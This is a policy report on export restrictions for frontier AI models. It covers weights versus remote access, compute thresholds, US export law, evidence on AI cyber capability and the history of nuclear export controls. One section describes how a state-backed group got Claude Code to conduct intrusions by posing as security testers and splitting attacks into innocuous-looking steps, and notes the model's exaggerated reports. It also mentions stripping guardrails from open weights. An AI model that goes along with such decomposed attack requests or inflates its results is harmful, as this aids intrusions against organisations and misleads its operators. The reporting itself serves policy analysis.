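# Export restrictions on frontier AI models and the argument that they destabilise international relations

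## Frontier models and the ways export law can reach them

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Governments wrote them for weapons and machine tools, and later for computer chips. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China began to apply them to the most capable AI models. Whether a state may decide which foreigners use an AI model, and what follows if it does, became a practical question in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they remained off worldwide for 18 days. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) quotes the order as applying to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside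 the United States".

Critics argue that such measures destabilise international relations. They say that when a government cuts off access, allies and importing states conclude that they cannot rely on its technology and lose trust in it. They also argue that a rival shut out of frontier AI may race to build its own, or may decide that a conflict now is less dangerous than inferiority later.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* appeared in the same month as the order and is an early example of the worry about allies. The claim about rivals needs separate evidence, because a country can lose trust in a supplier without coming closer to war with it.

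### Weights, know-how and remote access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, is an example. Three different things can cross a border when foreigners benefit from such a model.

One is the model itself, a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through a very large quantity of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Whoever holds the file can run the model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, though running it takes a server full of expensive chips. Copies are exact and work without any contact with the developer, so a state that regrets letting the weights go would have to find and erase every copy, which it cannot do in practice. The holder can also alter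 the model, for instance by training away its guardrails, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, these open-weight models appeal to customers because they can run them on infrastructure they control and modify them for their own purposes.

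Know-how is the practical knowledge that model developers keep in their heads and notes, such as how to clean training text, how to keep a months-long training run from failing, and what to test before release. It crosses a border when an engineer takes a job abroad or explains a method to a colleague there. A state cannot take back know-how that has spread, just as it cannot take back a copied model file, but know-how spreads more slowly and becomes outdated as methods change.

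Most people use a frontier model remotely, either through a website or through software that sends requests over an API, a channel that lets one program use another. The model runs on the developer's servers, which send back only the answer. The developer keeps the weights and can close an account, or the whole service, almost at once. Anthropic disabled its two models on the day of the order. Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown explain on Mondaq that it cut off Americans too because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

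A control on weights has to work before the transfer, because a government can do nothing afterwards. A government can restrict remote access later and lift the restriction again, which makes this kind of control useful as leverage. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an Indian Express opinion column on the Chinese draft rules of October 2026, argues that Beijing would require licences for transfers of weights, which hand over control, and leave API access open to keep foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider. The column infers this motive from the design of the rules, but a government worried only about misuse might also prefer a service that it can monitor.

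### Training compute

A law needs a line, and "most capable" does not supply one. Test scores arrive only after a model exists, and the tests themselves go out of date. Regulators have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. A developer can work it out in advance. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

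Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes roughly four more. Only active parameters count because many models send each token through only part of the network.

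A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would require an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is just below 10²⁶, one of several thresholds in the Chinese draft. Training on another two trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold.

The example also shows the weakness of the measure, since nobody would expect those last two trillion tokens to make a harmless model dangerous. Compute measures the effort put into training rather than the ability that results. Better methods let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will in time miss models that its drafters meant to catch. The formula also works best for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages, in which it learns by trial and error, need a separate count.

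### From controlled item to penalty

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exporting dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The sale of an Nvidia H200, a chip for training and running AI models, to a company in China shows how the rules work.

The first step in applying export controls is to identify the item. BIS keeps a control list that describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties and gives each entry a code, the export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have their own entries. Next there must be an export, which under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* means a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a file abroad therefore counts, as does shipping goods.

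According to a BIS brochure for new exporters, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and what they will use it for. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another.

A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, because BIS can approve applications. It judges each one under a review policy that it announces beforehand. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents, for buyers in China and Macau, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though the chips still needed a licence. Much of what governments call tightening or loosening happens through changes in review policy, which the control list does not show.

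Exporting without a licence can lead to imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to a warning about Huawei chips reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Losing export privileges may be the worst of these for a company that depends on foreign trade.

Export law also includes end-use controls, which depend on the purpose of a transfer and can cover items that are not on the control list. BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy* forbids unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, an exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is meant for the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other states. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability,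 even if the exporter avoids confirming it.

### Where a model fits in the law

AI models don't fit neatly into these categories. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that a trained model could count either as software or as technology, which in export law means the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Software is normally controlled only if it is specially designed for a listed item, and technology only if it is required for one. A model trained to guide one kind of missile would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions is hard to describe as required for any particular listed item. Information in the public domain is also generally exempt, which excludes most open-weight models from control.

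The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models in mind, as the Mayer Brown lawyers point out on Mondaq. In January 2025, BIS avoided relying on that word by writing a separate entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the largest closed models. It removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

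Transfers of weights and know-how are also harder to detect than shipments of goods, which customs officers can inspect, because they can happen over a network connection or in a conversation. SIPRI notes that enforcement then depends on audits and digital forensics, usually after the transfer has taken place.

The deemed export is the main instrument for controlling know-how. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its own office, American law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Citizens, green-card holders and refugees with protected status do not count as foreign persons. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains the rule by noting that working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection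 that reveals the technology and spoken or written exchanges about it.

Export law treats using a controlled item differently from learning how it works. The University of Pittsburgh advises researchers that a foreign colleague in the United States may operate a controlled instrument without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology behind it. By analogy, a foreign engineer who chats with a finished model is operating it, while one who reads the training code is receiving technology. The analogy is weaker inside an AI company. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of an employee who tests an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. The model's answers may themselves be controlled information, in which case the test releases that information to the employee.

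### Is-informed letters

BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule that binds everyone, but it can instead send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that a named transfer now needs a licence. Several end-use controls give BIS this power. Under § 744.22, for example, it can send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in one of the listed countries.

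The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, some weeks before it published its October rule on chip exports to China, so the government could act while it was still drafting the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports a trade lawyer's complaint to a defence industry conference that the letters cover items not on the control list and treat companies unequally. A competitor with a similar product may receive no letter and go on selling. Foreign customers are in a worse position, since they may learn of the requirement only when deliveries stop.

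### The older guidance on cloud services

These controls apply to remote access only if it involves an export. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that it did not. In reply to an enquiry about renting computing power over a network, BIS (2009) wrote that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS made exceptions for a provider that also sends controlled software or unpublished manuals, and for one that knows its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

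Two more opinions followed. BIS lists the first, from January 2011, as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with customers who send data to a program on an American server and receive the results without downloading the program. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the program was restricted encryption software and the user was a foreign government.

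The 2009 opinion is quoted most often, but it is the weaker authority for AI models. It concerned a provider that rented out bare computing power and could not see what customers ran on it, whereas a developer of frontier models supplies the capability as well as the machine. The 2014 opinion comes much closer, since it concerned sending data to someone else's program and getting a result back, which is a fair description of using a chatbot. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in such a case, so if a model's answer contains controlled technical information, the answer could be an export even though the model never moved. That reasoning would cover particular answers, but it is much harder to extend to every use of a model by every foreigner.

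In 2026 the Commerce Department moved away from the older view twice. The June letter treated API access to a model as a release of controlled technology, a position that Mayer Brown's lawyers call novel. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, then required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other states under an American arms embargo. This requirement does not regulate the use of models, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance.

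Both law firms doubt that BIS has the authority and point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency express power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. The bill is evidence that BIS lacks this power, but not proof, because legislatures sometimes write down powers that an agency already claims. However, according to WilmerHale, BIS itself had argued for the bill, which weakens any claim by the agency that it didn't need one.

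## Why governments treat frontier AI as a strategic capability

The Commerce Department extended export law to remote access as evidence mounted that frontier models could break into computer networks with little human help. Governments also want the models for their armed forces and economies, but the cyber evidence is the most specific, and outsiders can check part of it.

### Cyberattacks by AI models

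Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that until 2025 attackers used language models mostly as assistants, for instance to improve phishing emails or write malware faster. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group went further in a campaign that the company detected in September 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

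The operators told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

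Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It also found that the model's reports were often exaggerated and included, for example, passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the company's own estimate, based on records that outsiders cannot inspect. The group never held the model's weights, which is important for export policy. It used ordinary accounts, which Anthropic closed over the following ten days. A hostile state can therefore do damage with remote access alone. A provider can end that access, but in this case it did so only after some of the intrusions had taken place.

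Controlled tests provide better evidence of what models can do. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test built by the institute, a British government body that assesses frontier models. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

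In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulation, aimed at industrial systems, which the April version had failed to finish.

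Nobody was defending these networks, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute also tracks the longest tasks, measured in expert working time, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two new models then exceeded that trend. The latest figures are very uncertain because the institute has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

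Some of the alarm comes from companies that profit from it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers need enormous investment to pay for training, and that they mix news of small improvements with announcements about how dangerous their models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined this suspicion in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen benchmarks, some with results reported by the developers themselves. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

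OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

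In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single web file let it run commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. These results partly fill the gap left by the British test, but hardened software is still easier to attack than a network with people watching it, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber functions. The release came too late to influence the American order of June, but a month before China's draft rules.

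### Military and economic reasons

A week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and the intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to buy them from several suppliers. It also directs the defence and intelligence agencies to help private developers protect their models, including against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting and better security at data centres.

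NSPM-11 shows why officials might want to limit exports, although it sets no limits itself. A government that plans to gain a military advantage from a model has a reason to keep that model from its adversaries. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The United States thus treats a supplier's power to switch off a model as a threat to its security, and other governments can reason the same way about American suppliers.

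The economic argument is also about dependence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. The committee compares them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The Homeland Security Committee believes that China gives models away to make other countries dependent on them, and that it has now begun charging for them.

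This is a good reason for the United States to restrict Chinese models at home, but a poor one for withholding American models abroad. If a country gains influence by having foreigners depend on its models, then China can win that influence over any foreign customers the United States turns away. The economic and military aims therefore conflict, and the case for export restrictions has to rest mainly on security.

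### The case for restriction

The case for treating frontier AI as a strategic capability starts with who gets access first. A new model may be able to find flaws that earlier models missed in the software used by hospitals, banks and power companies. Defenders who get the model first can repair those flaws. A hostile intelligence service with access on the same day would find many of the same flaws and use them before the repairs were ready. Even if everyone eventually gets the capability, delaying attackers' access prevents harm.

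Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first, through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. Spending on the search for flaws rose sharply at the same time, so an earlier model might have found many of them too. But the companies were finding flaws in their own products that attackers might otherwise have found first.

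A lead over rivals also gives governments and developers time to be careful. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. People who want more safety work before frontier AI advances further therefore have a reason to want a larger lead. Others see the lead as a reason to move quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

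Finally, a government can correct an unnecessary restriction more easily than a harmful release of weights. If it restricts a model for six months and the model turns out to be harmless, foreigners have lost six months of use. If it allows the weights to be released and the model turns out to be dangerous, it cannot recall them, whereas it could have cut off remote access. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes the weights also gives up the chance to watch for misuse. A cautious government will therefore restrict first and relax later.

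This is a strong argument for controlling weights and releasing dangerous capabilities in stages, but a weaker one for excluding people by nationality. The spies of 2025 had already lied to the model about who they were, and a rule against foreign users would have stopped them only if Anthropic could have established who was behind each account. Many of the defenders are foreigners too, since a hospital in Manchester runs much of the same software as one in Boston. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, though they add that most successful intrusions still come from basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. If the aim is to give defenders access first, it makes more sense to vet users by what they do than by their nationality.

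### How far behind the others are

A restriction can delay access to a capability only until somebody else offers it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

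The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on an earlier Chinese one.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed on cyber skills. UK AISI found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and that the lag had fallen to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks but only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

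In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest models finished in 6 and 7. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

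Those results put Kimi K3 well behind in writing exploits, but its performance on the simulated network is less reassuring given the dates. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3, averaged 16 steps on that network, and no model finished it until Mythos Preview did in April. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights. So within months of the first success by any model, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that sometimes succeeds, without a provider monitoring its use.

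The comparison may also overstate the gap that an ordinary attacker would face. The testers switched off the American models' guardrails to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting attacks. People using the public versions of the American models will meet refusals that did not affect the scores. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also based on a single benchmark, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

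Some accounts say the gap has almost closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that it "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference at around 3 per cent in October. These figures compare scores, and a small difference in score can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trail closed models by an average of 8 points. That is only about 5 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about 152, but it corresponds to the four-month delay. An average over many tests can also hide the abilities that matter most to a security official, as the V8 result shows.

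### What several months allow

UK AISI says the delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. In four to seven months, a software company can search its products for flaws and fix them, and customers can install the fixes if they act promptly, though many won't. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A factory whose control equipment is too old to patch can't replace it in half a year.

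Armed forces take time to adopt a new AI model. NSPM-11 allows 120 days just to review how agencies buy AI models, which is more than half of a seven-month lead, and training people to use a new model comes after that. Each model is exclusive for a limited time, so the United States can have a lasting military advantage only if it keeps producing better ones.

A restriction also becomes less useful over time. Once a hostile state has a comparable model of its own, the restriction no longer denies it much, but allies and ordinary customers who would have preferred the American model still go without it. The case for restriction therefore supports measures that expire. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she reviewed implied that a larger lead was always better.

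### The dispute over chips

The American rules on selling advanced chips to China are a test of whether denying technology to a rival works. Since the main rule of October 2022, Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, and open-weight models have moved closer on the British cyber tests. Sceptics can fairly say that if chip controls did not widen the gap, controls on the models themselves are unlikely to do better.

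Defenders of the controls reply that China is still short of computing power and has kept up by following American developers closely. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, copy proven methods, or use the same training data more cheaply. Some may also use stolen secrets or smuggled chips.

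The figure of 13 to 14 months is a counterfactual estimate, so it deserves caution. Still, the reply answers the sceptics' main point. A stable gap does not show that chip controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed without them. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could now widen to as much as nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

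If the reply is correct, it also strengthens the case for restricting the models. Chinese developers need access to American models to learn from them, and cutting that access could slow them down in a way that chip rules cannot. In ChinaTalk's example, following is worth about six months of progress. If American developers then held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have that much less to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly change. But cutting off access for training calls for finding and blocking the accounts that collect answers. A ban on all foreign users is far broader than that, and it does nothing about published research or smuggled chips.

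### Secrecy and public debate

The way the United States decides on restrictions has also drawn criticism. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the process securitisation. In security studies, the term describes officials presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, which a small circle then takes outside ordinary politics. Her main example besides the June order is the executive order of 2 June 2026, which gives the American government a voluntary first look at new models above a classified threshold.

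Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials. She objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, using undisclosed criteria, and that those they exclude have no clear way to challenge the decision. She notes that the European Union also claims the power to examine models, but under published articles of its AI Act. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, cannot easily refuse a nominally voluntary request. Hurel also fears that the focus on a few closed models distracts from open-weight models and from basic protections such as secure logins.

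There is a case for secrecy, which RUSI partly accepts. Hurel sees reasonable grounds for giving vetted experts fuller access than the public and allows that some criteria may have to stay classified. A description of an unpatched flaw is useful to attackers, which is why OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra exploited in one of its tests to the software's maintainers. Publishing a threshold would also help developers stay just below it. Public rule-making is also slow. If a consultation takes six months and the lead lasts seven, only a month of the lead will remain when the rule arrives.

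These reasons justify keeping flaws and some test details secret for a limited time, but not hiding who makes the decision, which harms count, or how a foreign hospital can ask for an exception. A government can publish a good deal about its tests without helping attackers. UK AISI, for example, has released the number of steps in its simulated attack, each model's success rate and its own doubts about the results, which is enough for outsiders to debate whether a restriction makes sense.

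## Nuclear export controls from 1946 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The United States has tried before to keep a strategic technology from every other country, including its allies, when Congress banned the sharing of atomic information in 1946. Within a decade the government had largely replaced the ban with an arrangement that let other countries buy civil nuclear technology if they allowed inspectors to check how they used it. Historians now know a good deal about which countries suppliers helped, which they refused, and which built a bomb, so the nuclear case allows a fairly direct test of both policies.

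### From partnership to the Act of 1946

British and American scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' efforts. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, also bound each country not to use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* explains that Britain let the President set the terms for sharing any industrial benefits after the war because the United States was carrying most of the burden of production.

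In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a further note, which said that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Both documents were secret. After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the 1944 note, and the Secretary of War asked the British for a photocopy.

The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. An encyclopaedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, reports that McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if senators had known of the agreement. McMahon may have said this only out of politeness, since the military wanted exclusive control of the bomb anyway.

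The Act made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", even to allies. The term covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of their explosive material and the use of that material for power. The ban was temporary on paper, as the text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) provides for sharing industrial information once "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use exist. Nobody had yet devised such safeguards, so the United States shared nothing for the time being.

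### The British bomb

British ministers were leaning towards a bomb before Congress passed the Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), a blog post by British government historians, cites Peter Hennessy's view that the ministerial committee on atomic matters had an "atomic bias" from its creation in August 1945. When Churchill, by then in opposition, told Parliament that November that he assumed the making of atomic bombs was already agreed, nobody challenged him. In December, eight months before the Act, ministers approved a reactor to produce plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials.

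The best-known British remark on the subject came in October 1946, after the Act, when the economic ministers wanted to drop a costly uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, answered that Britain had to have "this thing" whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In the fuller version that historians usually quote, he also complained about how the American Secretary of State had just talked to him, which suggests that resentment of the Americans helped to win the argument over cost. The quotation should be treated with some caution because it comes from Michael Perrin, an official who repeated it on television in 1982. According to the British Academy's introduction to a collection of cabinet papers on the bomb, the papers also contain scarcely any trace of the idea that a great nation should ultimately trust only itself. They give more practical reasons, such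 as influence with the United States and a place in disarmament talks.

On 8 January 1947, a small committee that met only once, without the ministers who controlled spending, formally decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. Britain could not afford the programme, but it also had no guarantee of American protection, since NATO was not founded until 1949.

The American cut-off therefore did not cause the British programme, but it removed the main alternative, continued partnership with the United States, and made the programme easier to defend in cabinet. It is doubtful that the cut-off brought the bomb forward. Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been pressing President Truman for cooperation since August 1945, and with American data his scientists would probably have finished sooner than October 1952, when Britain tested its first bomb off Western Australia. Talks in 1949 about closer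 cooperation on weapons might have changed the programme, but they collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on its bomb project, as a Soviet spy early in 1950.

The British case partly supports the destabilisation argument, which holds that denying access breeds distrust, racing or conflict. The cut-off caused resentment and duplicated work, but it did not break the alliance. American bombers were flying from British bases by 1948, and both countries joined NATO in 1949.

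Congress reopened the exchange in steps. Its *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to communicate certain restricted data to other nations. A much wider exchange followed in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Under the present law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 42*, the President may share military atomic information with a country that makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. For weapon designs, Congress added the condition in 1958 that the ally must already have made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain thus regained access by building a bomb, which the Act had been meant to make harder, and other allies could see that they might gain access the same way.

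Britain kept its weapons after the exchange resumed. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, every British government has wished to acquire, keep or renew its nuclear status. This is further evidence that the Act was not the main reason for the programme, although a state has less reason to give up a bomb it has already paid for than to forgo one it has not started building.

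### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain tested one in 1952, and both countries would soon be able to sell reactors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different policy in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main task became inspection, and it never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described.

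In 1954, Congress changed the law to let American companies export civil nuclear technology to countries that signed a cooperation agreement. Officials expected the trade to bring influence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report, which argued that American pre-eminence in civil nuclear technology would help win acceptance for inspections. Later officials added that a country's deal with the United States promotes non-proliferation better than its deal with a competing supplier would, an argument made in New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*.

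The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this policy into law for most of the world. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Three articles matter most for exports.

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any other state make them.
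- Article III requires the other members to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids every member to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

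In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article VI all members promise to negotiate on disarmament. A contributor to the historians' forum H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) disputes the common view that the treaty was a fair exchange, and argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for reasons that were not noble. The two accounts are compatible, because superpowers that wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb had good reason to offer them reactors in exchange for their agreement.

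The weak point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that Article IV does not exclude the technologies most useful for making a bomb. A member can learn to enrich uranium under inspection and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Why inspectors could enforce it

Producing fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One method is to use an enrichment plant to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to around 90 per cent for a typical bomb. The other is to run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and extract the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing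 plant.

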